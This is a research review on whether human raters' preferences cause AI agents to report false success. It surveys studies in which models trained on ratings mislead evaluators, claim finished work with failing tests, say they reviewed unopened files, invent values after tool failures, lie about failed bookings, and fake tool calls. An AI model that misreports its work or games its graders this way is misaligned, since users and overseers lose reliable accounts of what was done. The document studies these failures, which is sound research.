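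The researchers multiplied how often people relied on strengthened answers by how often those answers were wrong, and called the result overreliance risk. For GPT-4o, the best of their three models from 2024, the risk was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. This figure measures how often people would rely on a confident wrong answer. It doesn't measure how often they would make a poor decision, because relying on an answer that is 85% likely to be right is often sensible.

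### Hedges that fall on the wrong answers

People who can't check for themselves benefit from hedges only if the hedges fall mostly on wrong answers. The puzzle study in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* compared two ways of placing them. In one group, the researchers used their own knowledge of the right moves to hedge 36 wrong moves, about half of the wrong ones, and no right ones. In another, they asked the model how likely it thought each puzzle piece was to be the one its partner meant, and hedged the moves where its belief was spread widely. This table compares both groups with people who saw the same detailed messages without hedges:

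| Who chose the moves to hedge | Type of move | Accepted by the group without hedges | Accepted by the group with hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Wrong, hedged | 59% | 34% |
| Researchers | Right, never hedged | 79% | 74% |
| Model's own uncertainty | Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Model's own uncertainty | Right, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Model's own uncertainty | Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |

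The researchers' hedges helped people reject wrong moves and had little effect on right ones. No deployed model could place hedges so well, because it would have to know which moves were wrong. The model's own hedges fell on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, only slightly better than random placement, since nearly two thirds of the moves in the study were wrong. The drop from 57% to 41% could be chance, and people became much less willing to accept the right moves that the model had hedged. Lower reliance, which Kim and colleagues also found with first-person hedges, helps only if it mainly affects wrong answers.

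Another group read the original messages and could also see the board. The messages sounded almost as confident to them as to people who couldn't see it (83 against 86 out of 100), but they accepted only 30% of wrong moves, compared with 78% for people who had the message alone. They also accepted fewer right moves (65% against 79%), so seeing the board made them more cautious overall, but they were far better at telling right moves from wrong ones. This is the clearest evidence that an easy check can cancel the effect of confident wording.

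Each group had only 41 to 43 people. Participants judged recorded games, so their choices did not affect the puzzle. They also chose whether to accept a move, not which message they preferred, so the study measures reliance rather than approval.

### Raters with limited time

Most raters can check some things but not everything. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* put its evaluators in this position. For question answering, 35 people had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, with the passage in front of them, after reading a model's argument for one of the answers. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write tests and run it. The evaluators earned more when they were right.

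The models, both from 2023, learned from three different rewards. One reward model imitated people's judgements on the same question-answering task, another learned from Chatbot Arena votes, and the reward for programs was passing two simple tests. The researchers then measured how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs as correct:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
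|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before RLHF, only the programming evaluators rejected more than two thirds of the wrong outputs, the threshold for scores of 4, 2 and 1. After RLHF, no group did. The study counted evaluators who were exactly 50% sure as rejecting the output, so the share of wrong outputs they rejected with confidence was probably even lower.

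The programming students made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training some passed all three to five of the student's tests. The researchers had chosen the training reward to resemble how people check code, after a pilot in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The model seems to have learned to pass that kind of test without learning to solve the problem.

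Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems with the training. The software cut each passage so short that the model lacked the information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being right. The original researchers replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation, though their paper doesn't mention the cuts.

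Chandna and colleagues then reran the setting that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned to do little better than guess, so access to the passage accounts for most of the improvement.

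The critics didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, rerun the other reward model for questions or retrain the programming model, although the software had also cut about 30% of the programming problems short. Their criticism makes it doubtful that ordinary RLHF produces models this misleading. It doesn't undermine the finding about the evaluators, who had the whole passage and still accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers before RLHF began. The rerun gives some reason for optimism about checking, because a reward model built from ordinary votes trained the model to be accurate once the reward model could compare an answer with the source.

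### How much checking is enough

Checking removes the advantage of a confident error when raters can easily determine whether the answer is correct before they score it, as when people could see the puzzle board. It reduces that advantage much less when raters run out of time, learn the outcome after scoring, or use a check that the model has already learned to pass.

Developers can't verify every response, but the two-thirds threshold gives a rough idea of how many they would need to verify. Suppose raters have a reliable answer key for a share v of the responses and catch every error in those, while catching errors in the rest at their usual rate, q. Their overall rate is then v + (1 − v)q. The evaluators who read the passages caught 59% of wrong answers before the model trained on judgements of the same task, and 35% afterwards. To catch two thirds overall, they would need an answer key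 for 19% of the responses before that training and 49% after it.

People's satisfaction ratings imply a 92% threshold, which would be much harder to meet. Even at the higher catch rate, raters would need an answer key for about 80% of the responses. That share would fall to about 20% if models rarely admitted ignorance and gave a reason whenever they did. When four of the 18 responses were explained admissions, those admissions scored only 1.41, and the share would be 64%.

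## Whether a dislike of hedged answers extends to reports of failed work

Most of the evidence so far comes from short answers, summaries and how-to texts. A dislike of "I think" and "I don't know" may matter less in an agent's report, because raters can often check the report against files and logs.

### Four reports of the same work

Suppose a developer asks an agent to change some code that comes with 40 automated tests. The agent changes the code and runs the tests, and 37 pass. It could finish with any of these messages:

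- "Done, everything passes."
- "37 of 40 pass, and here are the three that fail."
- "This should probably work."
- "I could not complete this."

When 37 tests pass and three fail, "Done, everything passes" is a false success report. A message that lists the three failures is an itemised failure report. "I could not complete this" is a bare admission, which is true but leaves out the 37 tests that pass.

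"This should probably work" is a dishonest hedge here because the agent already has the test results and is withholding them. "I think it's Port Vila", by contrast, is candid if the model is unsure. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it "should start normally". It hung when the user tried it.

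The code is the same in all four cases, so any difference in score comes from the report. Raters can fairly mark down the work for its three failures, but they are penalising honesty if they score the itemised report below the false one.

The earlier findings make different predictions about how raters who can't check would score each report. The last row shows what should happen if they can:

| Earlier finding | "Done, everything passes" | "37 of 40 pass..." | "This should probably work" | "I could not complete this" |
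|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wording hides errors | High | Lower, because the failures are in plain view | Slightly lower, because doubt may prompt suspicion | Low |
| Raters mark down doubt | High | High | Low | Probably low |
| Raters object to a missing answer | High | Fairly high | Fairly high | Lowest |
| Reward models and automatic judges penalise hedges | High | Unclear | Low | Probably low |
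| Easy checks expose false claims | Low | High | Low | Middling |

The predictions conflict most over the itemised report. It contains no hedge, so raters who only dislike doubt should score it as highly as the false success report. Raters who miss errors in confident text should score it lower, because it points out failures they would otherwise miss. The predictions also conflict over "This should probably work", which should score well above "I could not complete this" if raters mainly want an answer, but not if they mainly dislike doubt.

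A developer who trains an agent only on test results avoids the problem of biased raters. A grader that just runs the 40 tests gives all four reports the same score, so the agent gains nothing by lying or by being candid.

### Why the preference might carry over

Raters may read little besides the final message. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found they rarely watched their agents work. One described skimming the agent's closing summary of its changes and deciding the agent had done the right thing. Several treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, because test results are quicker to read than code. Developers who take this shortcut would catch the three failures if they read the test output, but not if they read only the agent's account of it.

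The developers also found agents' code harder to review than their own, and they felt they had to review all of it again after each revision. A paid rater may find this even harder, since the rater usually didn't write the request and doesn't know the codebase. But the 17 developers were users rather than raters, and 12 of them worked at the same company as the researchers. An employer can instruct raters to run the tests and pay them for the time. Some developers were also careful when the stakes were high, including one who read and approved every line of code for serious projects.

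A failure report may also disappoint people, as an admission of inability does. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people's trust in a robot fell by about 20 points when it failed at a construction task. After the robot apologised with a sad face, they regained 38% to 44% of the lost trust. The participants saw the failure themselves, so this measures their disappointment with the work rather than with a report about it. But someone who reads an honest report of failure has the same reason to be disappointed, which a false report would hide until the reader discovered the truth.

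### Why it might not

The itemised report is precise. "This should probably work" leaves the developer to find out what is wrong, while a list of three failing tests shows them where to start. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent with the plugin could have written "Standalone initialization with a mock client completed in 19 ms" and added that startup in the real program still needed to be checked. This states what the agent doesn't know without using "I think" or "perhaps", so a rater who dislikes vague wording would have little to object to.

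The itemised report also comes with code that passes 37 tests. In Zheng and colleagues' study of refusals, partial help made up for much of a missing answer. A report that says "I could not complete this" lacks that advantage, and raters would be right to prefer the itemised version.

Raters who run the tests will catch the false success report immediately, but passing tests don't verify every claim. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done". The tests were real, but the agent had pushed to the wrong repository, so a rater who checked only the test results would have approved the report.

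Failure reports also seem to be reliable. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building other agents, compared the agents' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion, and all nine unsupported reports were claims of completion. A rater who knew this could accept failure reports without checking them and spend the time checking claims of success.

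A false success report usually makes more work for the person who reads it. Yang and colleagues studied coding sessions in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. Sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time (the medians were 3 messages and 5.6 minutes). Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages during these episodes, compared with 17.9% of messages from other sessions. The 40.3% figure fell to 30.7% when the researchers excluded the messages in which users first challenged the claim.

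These figures don't show that users would have been happier with an honest report, because some of their annoyance was probably about the broken software. The sessions also include only false claims that users noticed. Users have to deal with the consequences of a false report, whereas a paid rater who approves one moves on to the next task. If people value honest failure reports mainly because of those consequences, ratings from users should favour honest reports more than ratings from paid raters do.

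Research on robots and chatbots suggests that people can respond well to candour about mistakes. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) cites a study in which people thought agents that corrected their own errors were more capable than agents that made none. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that an apology in which the robot took the blame could restore more trust than a denial. But an agent that corrects its error has fixed the problem, while three tests still fail in the work the itemised report describes.

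*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment in which explanations worked best when they attributed the failure to outside causes. If raters respond in the same way, training that stops an agent from falsely claiming success could still teach it to add "these three tests were already broken" whether or not that was true.

### How beliefs about the agent could affect the score

Raters who think a task was easy may be harsher on an honest report of failure. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that raters judge an agent's actions by what they think it can do. A route along a cliff edge may be best for a skilled driver but terrible for a clumsy one, so a rater's choice depends on which kind of driver they have in mind.

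To test this, the researchers first showed people a video of a self-driving car that either drove well or drifted across lanes and crashed. Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious drives more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with 46 people in each group, and a third group that saw no video didn't differ measurably from either. The researchers analysed only the answers given with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary ratings could be different.

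The study did not involve failure reports, but its model suggests how raters' beliefs might affect their scores for such reports. In the model, a rater scores an action by its advantage, which is the value of what the agent did minus the value the rater expected from that agent. Suppose an agent's work passes 37 tests, each worth one point. A rater who thought the task was easy and expected 39 passes would score the work at −2, while a rater who thought it was hard and expected 25 would score it at +12.

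Rater expectations explain scores for a single report better than they explain comparisons between reports. A rater who compares two reports on the same task subtracts the same expectation from both, so it cancels out. The rater's beliefs can still affect the comparison by changing how plausible "Done, everything passes" sounds.

Suppose a rater can't check the work and thinks the agent has a probability p of finishing it. The rater also assumes that the agent always claims success when it finishes and does so half the time when it doesn't. The probability that a claim of success is true is then

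p / (p + (1 − p)/2)

Suppose finished work is worth 10 points, partial work with an itemised report 6, and partial work with a false report only 2, because someone still has to find the failures. If the rater thinks the task is easy and sets p at 0.9, an unchecked claim that the work is finished is 95% likely to be true and is worth 9.6 points on average. If the rater thinks the task is hard and sets p at 0.2, the claim is 33% likely to be true and is worth 4.7. With these numbers, the rater prefers the unchecked claim to the itemised report whenever p is above one third.

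This rater does not dislike candour. More accurate beliefs would not always help, either. If the agent finishes 90% of such tasks, trusting its claims is sensible, and the false ones will still score well. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about an agent's known limitations, or showing them how its current version behaves. That should help most on hard tasks where raters overestimate the agent.

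*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) gives some evidence that prior trust affects satisfaction as well as choices. People who were more comfortable delegating to AI before the session were more confident in the output afterward (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with their use of AI (0.53), but their output was no more complete or valid. The p-values imply that the study had only about 20 participants, and people who like delegating may differ in other ways.

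### Direct ratings of failure reports

A small search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which people rated candid and optimistic reports of the same work. The search left out older studies and any research on customer service or human workplaces, so such an experiment may exist.

The closest evidence from human judges comes from Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*. They gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a test run had crashed. The models responded under three sets of instructions. The baseline asked only for an accurate and helpful response. Another version also told the model not to claim anything it hadn't observed. The strictest required four labelled parts: status, evidence, limitation and next action. Human annotators who could see the record of the failure judged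 3,600 responses.

People who could see what had happened marked 74.9% of the baseline responses as useful, compared with 89.2% under the instruction to be transparent and 98.8% under the four-part format. False reports of success became much rarer in the same order, so these people did not seem to find honest reports less useful.

But "useful" was a label in a fixed rubric, not a preference between two reports. The share of responses labelled not useful (25.1%, 10.8% and 1.2%) was also close to the share that falsely claimed success (22.8%, 9.3% and 0.8%), so the annotators may have treated a false claim as useless almost by definition. The researchers don't report any check on whether two annotators would agree. None of the tasks involved partial success, such as 37 passing tests alongside some failures.

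Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, ran a closer test, but with automatic judges. Five models read conversations from a simulated customer-service benchmark, in which a database shows whether the agent did what the customer asked, and judged whether the agent had completed the task. Advani then compared conversations in which the agent falsely reported success with ones in which it honestly reported failure. The agent had failed in both, but the judges gave the false reports the higher failure score in only 18% to 30% of pairings, depending on the judge and the prompt. A rate of 50% would mean that they treated the two kinds of report alike.

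The judges were right that the honest agents had failed, but they often believed the dishonest ones. Because the conversations also differed in more than their endings, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite only the final messages of 50 honest failures to claim success, leaving the agents' actions unchanged. In one case, "I'm unable to process this refund" became a claim that the refund had gone through. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict in 11 (24%) of the 45 conversations whose original endings had explicitly mentioned failure.

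This is the same kind of comparison as the four-report example, and it suggests that an agent could gain from a false claim even when the judge has the full record. Advani calls the test preliminary, and the new ending did not fool the two judges in about three quarters of cases. People might be easier or harder to fool.

### An experiment that would answer the question

Yang and colleagues propose testing evaluators with an overstated, a faithful and an over-hedged report of the same work by an agent. Under their proposal, evaluators should give all three the same credit for the work but different scores for the reporting. The same test would work with human raters.

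Researchers would start with real coding tasks that an agent had partly completed and write the four reports for each. They would also need tasks that the agent had fully completed, with matching reports. Otherwise raters would soon learn that "Done, everything passes" is always false.

Two reports of identical work can't appear side by side, because the contradiction would expose the false one. Each rater should instead compare one of the reports with an alternative response that is the same for all raters, such as another agent's attempt at the task. The win rates of the four reports against that response would show how much the wording matters. A few extra versions, such as "I think 37 of 40 pass, and here are the three that seem to fail", would help to separate a dislike of doubt from a dislike of bad news.

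Half of the raters would see only the final message and a summary of the changes. The other half would also have the logs and be able to run the tests. The researchers should record whether these raters read the logs or run the tests, since they may skip checks that take time. Some raters in each half should have to build on the code afterwards, so that they face the consequences of a false claim as a user would.

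Raters would choose, see the full test results, and then choose again. People may stick with their first choice to seem consistent, so a separate group should see the results before choosing. To test the effect of beliefs, the researchers could take tasks from an easy batch and a hard one, and tell some raters how often the agent finishes tasks in that batch.

The experiment would have to be large to detect a small preference. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two win rates near 50%, at the 5% significance level, would require about 1,570 comparisons for each report in each condition, or about 12,600 for four reports with and without the means to check. A ten-point difference would require only about 3,100 in total, though several comparisons by the same rater provide less information than the same number by different people.

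If only raters who can't check the work prefer the false report, better tools and more time should fix the problem. If raters who could have run the tests but didn't prefer it, developers would need to run the tests and show them the results. If raters who have seen the three failures still rate the false report as highly as the itemised one, developers would have to score the honesty of the report separately from the work.

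## Whether false success reports by agents can be traced to rater preferences

If raters prefer "Done, everything passes" to an honest list of three failing tests, training on their choices could teach an agent to report false success. But agents could make such reports for other reasons. An agent may not know that its work failed, or its instructions may not say what to do when work fails. The three explanations predict different things:

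| Explanation | If the agent can see the failure | If instructions say how to report failure | If developers change the training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't know it failed | False reports disappear | Little change, unless the instructions make it check | Little change, unless training makes it check |
| The instructions don't cover failure | False reports continue | False reports disappear | Little change |
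| Training rewarded optimistic reports | False reports continue | False reports may fall, but return without the instructions | False reports rise or fall with the reward |

False success reports can have more than one cause. An agent that learned to sound successful may also have vague instructions and often fail to check its work. Even if training is responsible, raters may not be, because the rewards could have come from an automatic judge or a set of tests.

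### Failures the agent could see

The models that Zhu and colleagues tested had access to the record of the failed tool. Under the baseline instructions, 22.8% of responses still claimed success, and 28.3% contained invented details, such as a figure or quotation attributed to a file the model never received.

Zhu and colleagues divided their 100 tasks equally among five kinds of prompt, and false success reports were concentrated in certain kinds. In the first three models they tested (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron Super 3), the rate of false success was 85.0% when the user pressed for a definite choice. It was near zero when the request was neutral or urgent, or when the user expected a particular answer. In the remaining group, the user pressed the model to conceal the failure. The average across all five groups was 28.5%, so the rate in that group was at most 57.5%. Each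 group had different tasks, so some of the variation may come from the tasks rather than the pressure.

The low rates without pressure are evidence against a strong general habit of claiming success after a visible error. The models seem instead to have claimed success because users demanded an answer. Ratings could have trained this behavior too, since people give low scores to responses that leave them without an answer.

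The annotators labelled usefulness by a fixed rubric, and their labels don't show whether people reward false reports. They labelled 74.9% of baseline responses useful, and 28.3% of all baseline responses contained invented detail. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 3.2% of responses must have been labelled useful despite containing invented detail. For false success, the sum is 97.7%, so the annotators may have labelled none of the false success reports useful, or many of them. Zhu and colleagues don't report the overlap.

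### Failures the agent missed

Agents sometimes have good reason to think they succeeded. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task and then do a similar one after the tool had changed without warning. In one case, a calendar service had renamed its "attendees" field to "guests", and an agent that had used the old name used it again. The service accepted the request but ignored the unknown field, so it stored an event with no participants. The agent told the user that the event was scheduled.

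When the documentation was complete, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with a message, identified by keywords, that the task was done. In many of these runs, the agent did not know it had failed. In 97 runs the agent used the old form and then checked what the service had stored, and in 94 of those it corrected the mistake.

But some agents had the evidence and didn't use it. Agents with outdated experience succeeded only 49% of the time even when the tool definition they were given listed the new field or values. In another version, the service returned the stored record after every request, and success rose from 45% to 79%. But in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record that showed the error and didn't try again.

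Agents also differed in how often they checked their work. Qwen3.8-Flash looked at the stored result after every change and nearly always recovered. Three of the other five models never checked when the documentation was complete. So agents' ignorance of their failures may itself be partly a result of training. A rater who reads only the final message can't reward checking, because "the event is scheduled" looks the same whether or not the agent checked.

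Advani found a similar pattern in customer service. False success reports made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records. They made up 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also act on the system and see whether a fix had worked. An agent that doesn't know its fix has failed can learn this from the customer, who might say that the phone still has no signal. But the result also fits an agent that has learned to claim success only where nobody can contradict it. Advani doesn't claim that the customer's access caused the difference, because the telecom tasks differed in other ways and produced only 15 false reports.

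### What a short instruction changes

The best evidence for unclear instructions as a cause of false reports comes from Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, and made the tool return nothing usable. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value the tool's output didn't support, or if it declined to answer and gave a false reason.

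The rate of dishonest responses depended on the prompt. It was 10.17% with a neutral prompt and 14.10% with a prompt that told the model to base its answer on what the tool returned. It reached 24.67% with the standard prompt from CrewAI, a framework for building agents, although the researchers ran that test slightly differently.

The rate depended even more on whether the tool returned an error. When it did, the model was dishonest in 0.0% of responses under the 14.10% prompt and at most 1.2% under any prompt in that comparison. When the tool reported "ok" but returned corrupted, outdated or missing data, the average was 18.8%. The rate was highest, at 45.3%, when the tool replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". Some of those responses may have been harmless, because Sethi and colleagues count repeating an unusable value as fabrication, and few users would be fooled by an answer like "The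 balance is [REDACTED]."

Sethi and colleagues then instructed the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. Dishonest responses fell from 97 of 688 (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%). An instruction to verify the tool's output, with no approved way to report failure, lowered the rate only to 6.54%. This suggests that the model needed permission to report failure as well as a reminder to check. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool failed.

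Besides giving permission, the instruction listed what counts as a failure, including errors, empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text, which covers most of the failures in the test. Part of the improvement may have come from helping the model recognise a failure, which would support the ignorance explanation.

The improvement also doesn't rule out a default that the model learned in training. If training had taught a model never to say "I think", an instruction to begin every answer with a confidence level would still make it express doubt, but that wouldn't show that training had played no part. In the same way, a fall of 94% doesn't mean that training explains only the other 6%. When its instructions didn't cover the situation, the model fell back on defaults set by training, and in about one case in ten under the neutral prompt it misrepresented what had happened.

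In Sethi and colleagues' results, the automatic judge labelled only one of 5,111 responses as giving a value with a warning that it might be unreliable. Otherwise, the model either reported the failure or presented the value without qualification. This pattern fits a learned aversion to hedging, which preference training could produce, but other kinds of training could produce the same pattern, and they did not train any models.

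### Claims of work the agent never did

Unclear instructions are a weaker explanation for a false report when the user has asked the agent to describe what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five long reviewing jobs, such as checking the security of a billing service with 100 files. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had chosen what to review. All the files would have fit into each model's working memory. The researchers used the record of each run to determine which files the agent had opened, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

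Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything. In another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files, and in 19.6% it disclosed them.

These agents misled much more often than Zhu's models did under neutral prompts, even though no user was pressing them for a particular answer. The most likely reason is that they received no sign of a failure. A crashed tool produces an error message, but an unopened file does not. Sethi's results show the same contrast between tools that return an error and tools that return bad data marked "ok". Agents seem to report failure when they see an explicit sign that a step failed, and otherwise to report that the work is complete.

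Ignorance can't fully explain these false reports, because the agent had access to the record of which files it had opened. It may explain more when an agent delegates to other agents and relies on what they tell it. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate, the agents opened more files, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. They also quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on other agents' claims without verifying them.

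The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The researchers designed the jobs to be demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus.

Large differences between models suggest that training matters. Claude Opus 5 disclosed the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews, while GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 3 of 78. Each ran in its own developer's software, whose instructions could account for some of the difference. In Advani's customer-service data, the share of failures that ended in a false success report ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-Max. Vague instructions alone wouldn't produce a sixfold difference on the same tasks.

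### Two ways training could produce false reports

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations based on training. One is that whoever scores the agent's work can't tell a completed review from a convincing claim of one, so the claim earns the reward. Human raters could be making this mistake, and the paper cites the finding by Hosking and colleagues that assertive responses seem more factual. An automatic judge could make it too. In Advani's tests, no judge scored above 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing, and giving the judges the full task specification didn't help.

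An agent could also learn to make false reports without raters ever rewarding one. Suppose every review in training is short enough that the agent always opens all the files. "I reviewed every file" is then always true, and raters are right to reward it. But the agent could learn to end with that sentence without learning to check that it is true. The problem would only appear on a longer job, when the agent might make the claim without having opened every file. Even raters who could spot every false claim couldn't prevent this, because training would contain none.

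The first explanation predicts more false reports on harder tasks, because the work takes more effort but claiming to have done it doesn't. Smyth and colleagues note that METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, found more cheating on its hardest tasks. But Advani's data from AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, show the reverse. Among failures in which the agent explicitly reported success or failure, the share falsely reported as successes fell from 88.2% on the easiest tasks to 70.1% on the hardest. Those results come from older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and cover only two of the four agent designs. The other two always recorded "success" when they finished, whatever had happened, so their false reports may have come from how the software worked rather than from anything the model had learned.

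### What developers blame

The clearest statement from a developer concerns OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI did so in its 2025 system card for GPT-5, a published account of the model's safety tests. Smyth and colleagues don't specify whether the graders were people, models or programs. If they were people, this would be direct evidence that human judgements can cause false reports, but it would show only that the graders were fooled, not that they disliked candour.

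OpenAI's remedy was to train on impossible tasks and reward the model for admitting that it had failed. This might not have carried over to tasks that the agent could finish but didn't, because a reward for admitting that a task is impossible gives a model little practice at describing a job it left half done. In Smyth's test, the three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after that change, claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs, compared with 65.1% for the three Claude models. But the GPT models more often didn't mention the gap at all. Including those runs, 93.6% of the GPT models' incomplete runs were misleading, compared with 73.0% for the Claude models.

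OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 also reports that the model goes beyond what the user intended in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did. According to *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, this behaviour sometimes included lying to users. OpenAI described the absolute numbers as low, and the highest rate the article gives is about 0.25% of real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees. That is far below the rates in Smyth's test, but it counts different behaviour, in tasks not designed to provoke it.

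Some agents seem to adapt to an automatic scorer even when no human rates them. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026, some expected the scorer to read the records of their actions. According to Smyth and colleagues, METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 records. Faking tool calls is more extreme than writing an optimistic summary, but it shows that a model can misrepresent its work without a human audience.

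Training on human ratings may also do a poor job of correcting the problem. Smyth and colleagues cite research by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks in training and then misbehaved more widely. Standard RLHF safety training removed the misbehaviour in chat-like tests but not in tests where the model acted as an agent.

### A model before and after training on ratings

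The most direct test is to compare the same model's reports before and after it learns from ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) did this with Llama 3 8B and simulated users. In one task, a user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool always returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it.

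Williams and colleagues turned the ratings into thumbs up or thumbs down, trained the model on them, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle. The original model almost always behaved properly. After training, it falsely told users that their bookings had succeeded, tried to talk them out of booking, or carried on as though the tool had never failed. Across the researchers' tasks, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

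They also tried having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. Someone checking only for false success reports would have concluded that the filter worked.

Unlike the 2026 studies, this experiment shows that ratings can cause false success reports. The model could see the failure and its instructions stayed the same, so only the training can explain the change. But another language model played the users, and the researchers wrote the prompts that shaped its ratings. They therefore assumed that people penalise an honest failure report. Williams and colleagues think paid raters would be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it.

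### How much raters can explain

Rater preference can cause false success reports only if raters favour them, developers train agents on those ratings, and the training changes what agents report. Williams and colleagues showed only the last of these. Advani's test with rewritten endings provides some evidence that automatic judges favour false reports, but there is no comparable test with people. It is also unclear how much the training of commercial agents depends on human ratings rather than tests or automatic graders.

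Researchers could test the last step on real models without training anything, because some developers publish versions of a model from before and after preference training, such as the two versions of Tulu 2 that Leng and colleagues compared. Running Zhu's or Smyth's tasks on both would show whether false reports became more common. To find out whether raters were responsible, researchers would then have to train two copies of a model, one on ratings from people who saw only the final message and the other on ratings from people who saw the full record.

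Without such tests, nobody can say what share of false success reports comes from rater preference. It probably explains few of the false reports from coding agents. Ignorance and missing instructions account for many of the cases above, and the only developer to state a cause blamed graders who were fooled by appearances. Rater preference may matter more for assistants that make bookings or handle refunds, because the people who rate them often can't see whether the action succeeded.
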